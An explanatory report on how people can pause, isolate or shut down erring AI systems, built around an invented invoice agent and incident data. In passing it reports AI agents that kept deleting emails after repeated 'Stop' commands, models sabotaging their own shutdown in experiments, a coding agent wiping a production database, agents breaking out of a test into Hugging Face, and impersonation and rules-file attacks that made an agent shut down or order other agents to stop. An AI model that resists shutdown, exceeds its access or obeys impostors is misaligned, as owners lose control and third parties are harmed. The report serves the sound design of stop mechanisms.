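# How people can intervene in or shut down an AI system that errs

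## What human intervention in an AI system involves

Human intervention in an AI system is any act by which a person changes what the system does while it is running. The person may correct a single result, slow the system down, pause it, disconnect it from other systems or shut it down. An intervention that ends the system's operation, temporarily or permanently, is called a stop, and a mechanism for stopping a system is popularly known as a "kill switch". People need a way to stop AI systems because they go wrong in use in ways that testing did not reveal. Their accuracy declines as conditions change, attackers manipulate them, and technical faults break them. The need has grown with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, using tools such as payment, email or code. Agents can act on their own errors, so an agent with access to a bank account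 can send money to an account number it invented, while a chatbot that made the same error would only mislead its reader.

The provider of an AI system is the organisation that supplies it, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. An overseer is a person assigned to watch the system and able to intervene. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is a framework that grew out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. It stresses that oversight does not happen by accident, so somebody has to be assigned the role, train for it and have a position in the organisation that lets them exercise it. It adds that nobody can intervene without the understanding to recognise that action is necessary and the control to carry it out. Often one person has the understanding and another has the control. For example, a clerk may notice wrong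 payments but have no access to the system that makes them, while the engineer who has access never looks at a payment.

### An invented case: the invoice agent

A hypothetical company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. The agent makes 600 payments an hour, averaging €2,000 each, and the bank cannot recall a payment once it is sent. If a fault sends 5% of the payments to the wrong accounts, the company loses 30 payments an hour, worth €60,000, or €1,000 a minute.

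Halting the agent when nothing is wrong also costs €6,000 an hour in late fees and manual work. The overseer can therefore err through a missed fault, which lets a faulty system run, or a needless stop, which halts a sound one. In this company, an hour of a missed fault costs ten times as much as an hour of a needless stop. Elsewhere, a needless stop may well be the worse error, for instance where patients or a power grid depend on the system from minute to minute.

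### From one correction to permanent shutdown

Between leaving the agent alone and getting rid of it, the company has a good many options.

| Intervention | At the invented company | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Correct one output | A clerk changes the account number on one payment before it goes out | Everything else |
| Hold one case | A clerk blocks one invoice until the supplier confirms its bank details | All other payments |
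| Slow the system | The overseer cuts the agent to 60 payments an hour | A tenth of the payments; the fault now costs €100 a minute |
| Change a rule for a time | Until Monday the agent may pay only accounts it has paid before | Payments to those accounts |
| Pause | The agent sends nothing until the overseer releases it | The program, which keeps its place in the queue |
| Isolate | An engineer withdraws the agent's access to the bank | Reading and sorting of invoices |
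| Shut down | Staff end the program and must follow a procedure to restart it | Payment by hand |
| Retire | The company removes the agent for good | Payment by hand, or by another system |

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, ranks the milder interventions by the mental effort they demand. The easiest is to interrupt the system and wait. For example, a driver who halts automatic parking until a group of small children has passed only has to decide when to resume. Taking over the controls by hand is harder. Changing a threshold or a rule for the current case is harder still, because the person must foresee what the change will do. The next levels are changes made as experiments, then changes that take effect only in the future. The sixth and highest level is interventions in several linked processes with side effects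 on one another.

Herrmann derived this order from a psychological theory of how people plan their actions and did not test it. The order implies, plausibly, that people under pressure can manage only the crude interventions. A clerk watching €1,000 a minute disappear can press pause but would struggle to devise a better payment rule.

### Approval, supervision and emergency shutdown

Engineers usually classify human involvement by the person's position relative to a "loop". *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) gives the common definitions. A person in the loop approves every consequential action before it runs. A person on the loop watches alerts or a dashboard and steps in only for exceptions. When the person is out of the loop, the agent acts alone, with occasional guidance.

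Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, find the spatial metaphor unhelpful and replace it with a causal test of whether the system produces its output if the person contributes nothing. If it does not, the person is a gate. If it does, and the person could have prevented or changed the output, the person is a switch. An older scale of automation has neighbouring levels for a computer that acts if a human approves and one that acts unless a human vetoes the action within a limited time. Baum and Laux point out that the human's role changes in kind between these two levels, from gate to switch.

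A gate and a switch differ in what happens if nobody decides before the time limit. Suppose the invoice agent's only overseer leaves the desk for an hour. With a gate, the payments wait for approval, and the company loses €6,000 needlessly if the agent was working correctly. With a switch, the payments go out, which costs nothing if the agent is working correctly and €60,000 if it is not.

However, gates take a lot of staff time. If a person needs one minute to check a payment, checking 600 payments an hour takes ten people, and after a few hundred correct payments some of them have probably stopped reading. Baum and Laux do not count someone who clicks "approve" each time without judging anything as an overseer, even though the process cannot run without the click. Designers therefore tend to require approval only for selected actions. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* examines a public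 collection of "loops", written specifications that let a coding agent keep working without step-by-step prompting. Human approval appears in 36% of them, mostly for actions that destroy something, affect a live system, spend money or reach outsiders. The paper cites evidence that users trust plausible-looking plans too readily, and recommends putting the human check on the irreversible step. For the invoice agent, that means having a clerk approve payments when they are about to be sent, rather than approving the day's payment plan each morning.

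As users gain experience, they also rely less on approving actions in advance and more on interrupting the system. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, examined millions of interactions with its models. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users let the agent proceed without approving each action, but interrupted it more often when something looked unusual. This is encouraging, but it does not establish that the interruptions came in time or caught real faults. A programmer can also often undo a bad edit, while the invented company cannot undo a payment.

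Supervision does not have to happen in real time, but its timing limits what it can achieve. Baum and Laux distinguish watching in real time, reviewing afterwards, and setting limits in advance. An overseer who reads the invoice agent's log every evening can protect only the next day's payments. By then the fault has run for eight hours and €480,000 has gone. If the company instead holds every payment for ten minutes before release, about 100 payments are waiting at any moment, five of them misdirected, and an overseer can still stop those five. Under Baum and Laux's definitions, this is real-time supervision with a delay, because the person can act before the output takes effect. They suspect that limits set in advance may still work for fast and opaque agents where the other two modes do not.

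Emergency shutdown is also a switch, but it acts on the whole system and is used when the ordinary checks fail. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how people halt dangerous machinery and AI, Perez (2026) considers it narrower than oversight for that reason. It is broader in another respect, because a human doesn't have to trigger the stop. A machine can halt itself and then call someone, and certified flight-control systems can already take control from the crew.

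### Pausing a process and ending it

The automatic brake assistant in lorries illustrates why the distinction between a pause and an emergency stop matters. The assistant prevents rear-end collisions, but it also brakes when a car joining the motorway pulls in close ahead. Herrmann reports that some drivers switch it off at such places and sometimes forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a different button, which would suspend the assistant for a preset time, then reactivate it automatically and signal that it is back on. The system stays active in the background during the pause, and either the person or the system can resume the process at once.

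After an emergency stop, somebody has to restart the system, which may be slow and expensive. People know this, so they hesitate, letting a doubtful process run on or improvising ways around it. A company whose only control is full shutdown should therefore expect its staff to use it late.

Herrmann uses "intervention" only for temporary changes and calls a lasting change a "reconfiguration". Gaube and colleagues also count retraining and redesign as interventions, and this broader definition suits an overseer who has to choose among all of these options. Herrmann's distinction is still useful in practice. If drivers press a button to intervene at every slip road, for example, the driving assistant needs a permanent adjustment.

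Automatic resumption suits Herrmann's examples because in most of them the machine works as designed and the situation is unusual. When the problem is a fault in the machine rather than an unusual situation, the pause should last until a person ends it. If the invoice agent resumed by itself after ten minutes with the fault still in it, it would start losing €1,000 a minute again.

Pausing or shutting down an AI system does not guarantee a safe state, in which the system and whatever depends on it cause no further harm. If the invoice agent halts after sending a payment but before recording it, the clerk who takes over will pay the invoice again. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text, uses the term "safe state" where it requires a "stop" button or similar procedure for high-risk systems.

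### What a stopping arrangement has to settle

Perez objects to the term "kill switch" because it suggests a single mechanical act that takes a machine from running to not running. In his account stopping is an institutional practice, and the machinery only sets the bounds within which people can exercise it. He divides it into four questions:

1. What can people stop, at what place, how quickly, and with what harm to others? Perez calls these the technical affordances. A place where a stop can take hold, such as the model, its tools, a server or the power supply, is a halting point.
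2. Who may stop it, under what conditions, and against whose objection? This is interruption authority.
3. What evidence is enough? The evidence or event that starts an intervention is its trigger.
4. Whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or disputing a stop? Perez calls this epistemic standing. It settles whether a bystander's word will do or only an expert's.

*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026), an engineering proposal, has a list that looks similar: when to involve a human, who, in what form, and where. But its "where" is the channel through which the system reaches the person, not the place where a stop takes effect, and none of its four headings covers whose knowledge counts. That omission may matter little in designing an approval request, but it is a serious gap when an outsider is the first to see the harm.

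All four of Perez's questions are easy to answer for an escalator. The button stops the stairs at once, anyone present may press it, the danger is visible, and recognising it takes no expertise. Yet in February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him and a marked stop button for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee pressed it. He died ten days later. Needless stops also do harm, since an abrupt halt can throw riders off their feet.

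A fifth question is how many people must agree to a stop. It is easy to miss in the escalator example because one person can obviously press the button alone. Perez's second question establishes who holds authority, but leaves implicit whether each holder may use it alone. At the invented company, the finance director, the duty engineer and the payments clerk might all hold it. The company must still choose an agreement rule, written "k of n": 1 of 3 if any of them may halt the agent, or 2 of 3 if two must agree. If two must agree, a real fault costs the company €1,000 a minute while the clerk looks for a second person. If the clerk may act alone and halts the agent by mistake, the company loses €100 a minute until somebody restarts it.

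A red button that cuts the invoice agent's connection to the bank would only partly answer Perez's first question, because it wouldn't reverse payments already sent. The company would still have to decide who may press it. If anyone may, an impostor could too. Perez recounts the case of an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed a display name to match the owner's. The company would also have to decide whether one supplier's complaint is enough or whether somebody must first find thirty wrong payments in the ledger. The supplier whose money never arrived may be the first to know of the fault but can't reach the button, while the engineer sitting next to it sees a program that is running normally. If two of three people must approve the shutdown and the finance director is on a plane, the clerk and the engineer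 have to agree, and the company also needs an escalation procedure, with set steps and time limits for passing the case to people with more authority or knowledge.

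## How harmful AI systems have been stopped in past incidents

Perez tested his account of stopping AI systems against the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms that a nonprofit has compiled from published reports since 2020. In about 80% of the incidents he analysed, nothing stopped the system.

The May 2026 copy of the database holds 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 of them to develop his coding rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400. For each incident, the models read the database's summary and up to eight reports, without seeing each other's answers. They judged whether the AI system was central to the harm, what stopped it, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Excluding the 187 incidents in which AI was judged incidental left 1,213.

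Perez fixed the coding rules before the models began coding, and registered a procedure for settling their disagreements before applying it to the whole set. The procedure used his own judgement first, then six fixed rules. He counted any case still unresolved as a stop if either model had coded it as one, which worked against his thesis. Counting those cases as having no stop raises the share without a stop from 80% to about 86%.

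### What counted as a stop

Apologies, later patches, lawsuits and withdrawals of a system after the harm was complete did not count as stops. If a clerk at the invented company halts the invoice agent forty minutes into a fault, that counts as a stop, even though the company has already lost €40,000. Retiring the agent the next day does not count if the fault had cleared up on its own after forty minutes.

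In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry trailer that its cameras did not distinguish from the bright sky, killing the Tesla's driver. Weeks later a security robot in a Californian shopping mall hit and bruised a small child, then resumed its patrol. Perez does not record either system being stopped, although the mall withdrew its robots within days. He does record that Microsoft stopped its chatbot Tay, taking it offline within a day of its first racist and antisemitic posts.

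The rule is hard to apply consistently. Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Perez counts that as a stop, although the harm had already been done, as it had at the mall. The same difficulty arises with an autonomous bus in Toyooka, Japan, which hit a stone wall on 9 November 2026, the day its service began. The city suspended the service until it could confirm that the bus was safe, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1825* (2026). This suspension could count as a stop, like Uber's, or as too late, like the mall's withdrawal.

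A stop can also be temporary. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), a study of why organisations abandon AI systems, cites Uber's system as one that was not really abandoned, because the company continued testing in Pittsburgh. An intervention credited with stopping a system can come after the system has already been dropped. Perez credits an Australian court with stopping "robodebt", the government's automated debt assessments, but the government had already given up the method when the court set a debt aside. The share of incidents in which somebody cut a harm short is therefore probably below 20%.

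### Who stopped the systems

The 241 stops divide as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Private decision | 76 | The developer or another organisation withdrew or suspended it |
| Agency order | 58 | A regulator or other executive body ordered a halt |
| Court order | 41 | A judge ordered a halt |
| Infrastructure cut-off | 34 | A platform or cloud provider cut the system off |
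| Built-in technical stop | 32 | A mechanism inside the system halted it in real time |

Institutions made 209 of the 241 stops (87%). In 2021, for example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars, and in 2022 a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. Courts based 28 orders on public law, such as constitutional or human-rights law, and 13 on private claims.

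Perez concludes that technical means were decisive least often. However, the database is a poor source of evidence on them, because an automatic cut-off that works at once often prevents the harm, which may leave nothing to report. The 32 cases are therefore better evidence that institutions matter once harm is public than that built-in stops rarely work.

### What was missing when nothing stopped the system

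Perez found no incident in which stopping the system was impossible in principle. Nobody stopped the system in 972 incidents, although somebody could have in 340 of them. In 506 of the other 632, the technology to stop the system existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to stop it or compel someone else to. In the remaining 126, somebody would first have had to build the technology.

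COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, is an example of a system that no one with authority stopped. American courts used it in bail and sentencing decisions for years, while journalists documented its racial skew and defendants challenged it. It would have been easy to switch off, but the courts that heard the challenges did not halt it, and no other institution existed to review or suspend it. The Tesla and the mall robot, by contrast, lacked the technology to detect the hazard in time to stop.

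The balance reverses for physical harms and for agentic systems. Perez counts self-driving cars and patrolling robots as agentic systems, along with AI agents.

| Type of harm or system | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
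| Non-agentic system | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| System assisting a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic system | 5 | 30 | 14% |

Perez did not plan this breakdown in advance and calls it exploratory. It covers few AI agents. The 30 agentic systems that lacked technology were 15 vehicles, 8 robots, 6 software agents and one other system. The 51 physical harms include 18 cases involving chatbots and similar systems, mostly self-harm or harm from medical advice. The invoice agent doesn't fit either pattern neatly, because it is an agentic system that causes economic harm.

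Two incidents from 2026 suggest that software agents, too, can lack the technology needed to stop them. In one, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Nine seconds was too short for a person to notice the deletion, judge it and intervene.

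In the other case, described by the technology news site TMTPost (2026), an agent was deleting its owner's emails in bulk. The owner, Summer Yue, had the authority to stop the agent, but it kept deleting emails when she repeatedly sent the command "Stop" from her phone. It had deleted more than 200 by the time she interrupted the process at the computer. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, reviewed 22 published reports of agents exceeding their limits and found that in 13 the agent also continued rather than stopping.

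### How reliable the coding is

Before Perez settled their disagreements, the two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of incidents and on whether a stop was feasible in 60%. Some of that agreement is luck, because two coders who both answer "no stop" most of the time will often coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

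A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The models' kappa was 0.46 for the stop and 0.32 for feasibility, which implies that they would have agreed about 63% and 41% of the time by chance. Kappa for the stop was 0.77 in Perez's last pilot, which used a fresh sample, so the full set was evidently harder to code. *The CASE Framework* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.64 between models that sorted 62 failures of AI agents using a different scheme.

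Many of the disagreements about feasibility are about whether a stop counts as available when nobody could require it. Suppose the invented company could cut its agent off from the bank but no law obliges it to. One coder may class the stop as available and another as absent. The models disagreed in this way on 273 of the 972 incidents without a stop. Where no other rule applied, Perez classed the stop as available but unused, which worked against his argument.

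The main results hold when the analysis includes only the incidents on which the two models agreed. Of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically throughout, 83% had no stop. Authority was the missing element in 83% of the 469 incidents where both models judged a stop possible but absent.

But agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one collection of tests. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often. Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which his two coders had agreed and changed the coding of five. He had chosen hard and high-stakes cases, so the error rate across the whole set is probably lower, but nobody has measured it.

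### How deepfakes affect the result

One coding rule affects the legal finding more than the disagreements do. It classes harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as cases of missing authority. Perez reasons that these cases chiefly lack a duty to remove the content and a remedy that works across borders. He also accepts that nobody can reliably screen such content before publication, so another coder could reasonably class these cases as missing technology.

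Perez checked the rule's effect by reversing the 78 cases in which it had settled a disagreement. If those cases lacked technology instead of authority, missing authority accounts for 68% of the absent stops, down from 80%. This check understates the rule's effect, because the models also applied the rule while coding. Both models cited it in 249 of the 506 cases of missing authority. If those 249 cases lacked technology instead, missing authority accounts for only 257 of 632 cases, or 41%. Excluding them gives 257 of 383, or 67%. Missing authority is therefore still the more common problem outside this group, but the 80% figure depends heavily on how one classifies deepfakes.

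For some deepfakes, it is unclear who should receive an order to stop. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 incidents from the same database and found that neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of them. Deepfakes made up 80% of that group. In such cases, the platform carrying the content may be the only organisation an order can reach.

### What the databases leave out

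*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that an incident enters a public database only if somebody detects the harm, recognises AI as its cause, keeps a record and reports it. The database must then pick up the report and accept it as within its scope. Sudden, dramatic harms to vocal English-speaking victims are more likely to be included than slow or systemic ones. Companies know most about their own failures, but the AI Incident Database attributes their reluctance to share them to liability, since a claim for damages requires an established harm.

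Early stops are therefore among the events most likely to be missing from the database. If the clerk at the invented company halts the agent after two minutes, the company has lost one payment of €2,000 and no newspaper will report it. The database includes near harms but doesn't label them consistently, so nobody can use them to estimate how many successful stops go unrecorded. It also cannot show how often people halt systems that are working properly, so there is almost no evidence on needless stops.

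Public incident records may miss AI projects that are abandoned before deployment. In the records that *To Build or Not to Build?* examined, 77 of 91 abandoned systems had already been deployed. But the 28 practitioners in its small survey described 12 AI projects that their organisations had abandoned, many of them before deployment. They also described five that they thought should have been abandoned but were not.

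Public databases of AI incidents overlap little. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) compared incidents with "agent" in their titles from two databases, 20 from one and 16 from the other, and found only six in both.

### What other incident studies found

Studies of AIAAIC, the other database, also find that stops are rare. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,060 incidents and found that somebody discontinued the product or feature in 47 (4.4%) and removed content or recalled a product in another 11.4%. Those responsible made public statements far more often, in 51%. A language model did most of this coding too, but when the researchers checked it against human coders on 200 incidents, it was right about 87% of the actions. *To Build or Not to Build?* found lasting abandonment in 91 of 2,109 entries (4.3%). Both studies use AIAAIC, so their similar figures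 are not independent evidence.

These percentages are lower than Perez's 20% partly because they cover only discontinuations, whereas Perez's stops can include temporary suspensions. Who acts also depends on what is counted. Companies carried out 39 of the 47 discontinuations that Xiao and colleagues found, but private decisions account for less than a third of Perez's stops.

*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) found some mitigation in 6,893 of 9,705 news articles about AI incidents, or 71%. The systems may still have been stopped in only a small share of cases, because the study counts apologies, investigations, and even denial of responsibility as mitigation, along with withdrawing a service or restricting its features. Several articles may also describe the same incident.

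The evidence on autonomy is harder to interpret. Perez found stops in 18% of incidents with non-agentic systems, 23% with systems that assist a human decision and 32% with agentic ones. The difference remains when he controls for the type of harm, but it rests on his least reliable classification. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern for actual harm, which rises from 8% of records for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems. They decline to attribute this increase to autonomy, because the mix of real events and researchers' demonstrations also changes between groups. The increase Perez found could likewise have another cause. For instance, many of his agentic systems are self-driving cars, which in places such as California need a permit that an agency can suspend.

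## Choosing where a running system can be halted

An AI agent consists of a model, which produces text, and an ordinary program, which turns some of that text into actions. When the model writes a request to send an email, nothing happens until the program, which has access to the email account, carries it out. The model and the program usually run on different companies' servers, and the agent's messages, files and payments pass through services run by still other companies. People can therefore halt an agent at several places, but halting it at only one leaves something running elsewhere.

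### The six halting points

Perez identifies six halting points in a deployed agent.

| Halting point | Who usually controls it | What a halt there does | What carries on | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Ends new instructions to the agent program | Instructions already issued | Few people, if the provider blocks one customer |
| Access to tools | Deployer | Ends the agent's use of a service such as email or payment | The program, which may retry or use another tool | Other programs that share the same access |
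| Server running the agent program | Deployer or cloud operator | Ends the program | Tasks already passed to other services | Other programs on the server |
| Servers running the model | Model provider | Leaves the program without answers | The program and the actions it has already started | Every customer of those servers |
| Processors | Chip maker or regulator | Would withhold computing power | Effects on outside systems | Everyone whose work runs on those chips |
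| Power supply | Utility or data centre | Ends all computing at one site | Work at other sites and effects on outside systems | Everyone who depends on the site |

The agent program and the instructions it has already received remain in place whether the provider blocks one customer or shuts down the model's servers. If the deployer has set up a second model as a backup, the program may switch to it.

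The deployer has the most direct control over the agent's tools. But an agent that loses its email account may send the same message through a chat service, so the deployer has to block every tool that could have the same effect. Shutting down the server that runs the agent blocks them all at once, unless the agent starts again elsewhere. Cloud services often restart a stopped program automatically, because a program that stops has usually crashed.

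Halting an agent through its chips is mostly a proposal so far. Export controls restrict who may obtain advanced chips, but they don't let anyone switch off a chip already in use. Researchers have proposed chips that work only while the manufacturer or a regulator keeps renewing their authorisation. A system would then halt unless somebody acted to keep it running, the reverse of the usual default. A missed renewal would also halt every system on those chips, including those working correctly.

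Cutting the power is even cruder. It stops computing at only one site, may corrupt the logs that investigators need, and doesn't recall messages or reverse payments the agent has already sent.

An incident in July 2026 revealed a halting point missing from the list. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a test exchanged messages through a shared store of software components. Closing that store would have cut the agents off from one another. About 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A victim's defences can therefore end an attack even when nobody knows whose agent to switch off, but they protect only that victim.

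### Narrow and broad interventions

Most places where a running system can be halted allow both narrow and broad interventions, as Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) explain in *AI Kill Switches*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. On a network, an operator can block one internet address or cut the connections between many. In a data centre, staff can disconnect one chip or the whole building. Broader interventions cause more disruption for people who have nothing to do with the incident.

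A narrow intervention is possible only if someone has built it beforehand. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access did not return until 1 July.

The right breadth also depends on the kind of incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the provider can block that person's address or account. If an agent has escaped from its test environment without its operator noticing, several organisations may have to act together and accept more disruption. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest four questions for matching an incident to a measure:

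1. Where does the incident originate?
2. What is the least disruptive measure, or combination of measures, that will halt it?
3. Who controls that measure, and how can one contact them?
4. How will anyone verify that it worked?

A deployer can and should answer the third question before any incident, because looking up a cloud operator's emergency number during one takes time. The second question is harder to settle in advance, because the least disruptive measure may fail and the overseer often has to choose before knowing what the fault is.

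### Why typing "stop" is only a request

A typed "stop" reaches the model as more text. The model may end its work in response, but nothing compels it to. Summer Yue's agent, for example, kept deleting emails after she told it to stop. In some experiments, models have sabotaged their own shutdown mechanism.

Even if an agent agrees to stop, its reply doesn't halt the system. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study in which researchers tried to manipulate agents on the chat platform Discord, one agent announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding. It still answered each time somebody new addressed it, because it had no way to ignore messages or halt its own process.

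A deployer can also cut off an agent's access by revoking a credential, which is a password or digital key that lets a program use an account or service. Once the deployer revokes the agent's key to a payment service, that service rejects the agent's requests whatever the model writes. According to Perez, a halt is possible even if the model generates text resisting it, because the program is conventional software and conventional measures stop it.

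Software controls labelled "cancel" can be as unreliable as a typed "stop". In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used frameworks (software kits for building agents), using small programs without an AI model and recording when each action took effect. In all six, some actions took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Five of the frameworks allow developers to require human approval before an action, but all five let another action through while the person was still deciding.

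The leak occurs when the agent starts two actions in the same step and only one needs approval. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on one framework, LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled alongside the approval request went ahead during the pause, and none of the 694 scheduled for later did. A faster reviewer could not have prevented the leak, because the second action finished before the framework handed over control.

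How often this happens in practice is uncertain. When Khan connected real models to unmodified frameworks, the leak occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs, but Khan had written the tasks. On more naturalistic tasks, the models took consequential actions one at a time and the flaw did not show up.

Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that every action must pass through before it takes effect. The gate blocked every violation found in the tests and added about a millisecond to each action. It offers no protection if the agent can bypass it.

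### What revoking access can miss

Revoking an agent's credential may also fail to stop its work, because the agent may have already used that credential to create others or to hand a task to a service that never checks it again. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which a controller receives confirmation that a task is cancelled, revokes the agent's credential and sees the agent's process end. All three signs are genuine, but a task already in another company's queue can still go ahead.

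*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking an agent's authority should also invalidate every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents. This does not stop tasks that a queue has already accepted. For those, Zhu and Wang propose a "fence" at the service that performs the final action, which rejects anything that relies on the old permission, no matter when it was queued. In their tests, an action scheduled before the halt still took effect when the controller only cancelled the task or withdrew the permission without a fence. The service rejected the action when the permission had been withdrawn and a fence was in place.

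A fence also limits disruption to other work. If two departments share an agent and one withdraws its permission, shutting the agent down would also halt the other department's work. Zhu and Wang's design lets the agent continue with tasks that the remaining permission is enough to justify.

They also recommend reporting the result of a halt as "stopped", "still running", or "unknown". If a service doesn't reply, the result stays "unknown" no matter how long the wait. This matters for the fourth CSET question because a tired engineer may well assume that a service that doesn't reply has stopped.

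### Throttling, pausing, isolating and terminating

An overseer can throttle (slow down), pause, isolate or terminate an agent. Engineers should build all four controls into the systems around the agent. People need to halt an agent when its reasoning has gone wrong or somebody has manipulated it, and a control that depends on that same reasoning may then fail. For example, an invoice agent told to make no more than 60 payments an hour may exceed that limit if it loses track of its instructions, but it can't if the payment service accepts only 60 an hour. The agent must also be unable to change the limit, so the limit must not be kept in a file that the agent can edit.

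*Law at the Speed of AI* describes NVIDIA's Sentry design, which monitors an agent from hardware separate from the machine the agent runs on. NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of the agent's attempt to leave its boundary.

Throttling is usually a poor compromise for the invoice agent. At 60 payments an hour, a faulty agent still misdirects €100 a minute. If late fees and manual work are proportional to the payments delayed, delaying nine tenths of all payments costs the company about another €90 a minute, for a total of about €190. A full pause costs €100 a minute whether or not the agent is faulty. Compared with a pause, throttling therefore saves about €10 a minute if the agent is sound and loses about €90 a minute if it is faulty. Throttling makes more sense where even a short complete halt does serious damage, or where the overseer could tell from a few more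 actions whether the fault is real.

Pausing a system can introduce new errors. In Khan's tests, LangGraph resumed an interrupted step from its beginning, so an action the agent had completed before asking for approval happened twice. If that action were a payment, the supplier would be paid twice. Three other frameworks kept a record of completed work and avoided the problem.

Isolation works well while people investigate, because the program and its memory remain available. *Beyond Zero* (2026), a security proposal for companies that use AI agents, calls such a measure a containment. A containment withdraws some or all access from a person or agent that appears to pose a risk. Some containments end when the user passes an extra check, such as confirming their identity. Others last until the security team lifts them, perhaps after interviewing the user and their manager.

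Shutting down an agent takes more than ending one program, because the agent may have delegated work, scheduled an action for later or launched another program. Stopping the agent may also trigger further activity. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore proposes a coordinated shutdown. A separate controller checks records of what the agent has started, cancels running and waiting tasks, disables schedules and revokes access. It then looks for anything that could continue or restart. The method depends on records that are complete and that the agent cannot alter.

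### Protecting the stop mechanism

A means of stopping an agent also gives an attacker a way to disable it. *Agents of Chaos* describes how a researcher got the Discord agent to shut down by impersonating its owner. The researcher first changed their display name to match the owner's in a channel where the agent had already judged their requests suspicious. The agent noticed that the user ID did not match and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier exchange. There the agent judged identity mainly by name and tone, and obeyed.

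An attacker can also use one agent to stop others. Another researcher persuaded the same agent to keep its rules in a document that the researcher could edit, and later added a "security test day" that instructed the agent to make other agents shut down. The agent tried to do so.

A stop command therefore needs authentication, a check of who sent it. The mechanism must also check that the sender is allowed to order that particular intervention, since someone entitled to pause an agent may have no right to delete its files. Perez argues that both checks should run independently of the agent. In the Discord case, a password or security key verified by the agent's host would have exposed the impostor in either channel, regardless of what the agent remembered.

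Strict authentication can prevent the person who first sees a danger from stopping the system. Washington's transit authority once chose not to publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters, and it put up prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider. Perez imagines a similar problem in which an AI agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account. He recommends that equipment controlled by an agent have a manual stop that anyone present can use without a credential.

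The company can use the cost of misuse to help decide how strict each identity check should be. An impostor who pauses the invoice agent while it is working properly costs the company €100 a minute, while one who lifts a pause during a fault costs it €1,000 a minute. The company can therefore reasonably let any payment clerk pause the agent after an ordinary login, but require stronger proof of identity to lift the pause.

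Attackers can also sabotage the stop mechanism so that it fails when people need it. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, designed to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely in an emergency. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. A successful attack may go unnoticed until an emergency, so operators have to test the stop itself and restrict who can change its software. Keeping a stop separate from the machinery it protects does not make it secure if, like the plant's safety controllers, it runs on software that an intruder can rewrite.

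### Halting the invoice agent

Suppose the invented company has adopted the ten-minute hold on payments. The agent queues each order, and a separate payment service, which also pays the staff's wages, later sends it to the bank. When the overseer discovers the fault, 100 orders are waiting, and about five of them, worth €10,000 in total, are misdirected.

The company rents the agent's server and buys access to the model from an outside provider, so it cannot reach the processors or power supply for either. It runs the payment service on a computer in its own office. It therefore has the following options for halting the system.

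| Where the company halts the agent | Misdirected payments still to go out | What stops besides the agent's payments |
|---|---|---|
| The provider blocks the company's use of the model | About 5 (€10,000) | Other company tools that use the same model account |
| An engineer shuts down the agent's server | About 5 (€10,000) | Reading and sorting of invoices |
| An engineer revokes the agent's access to the queue | About 5 (€10,000) | Nothing |
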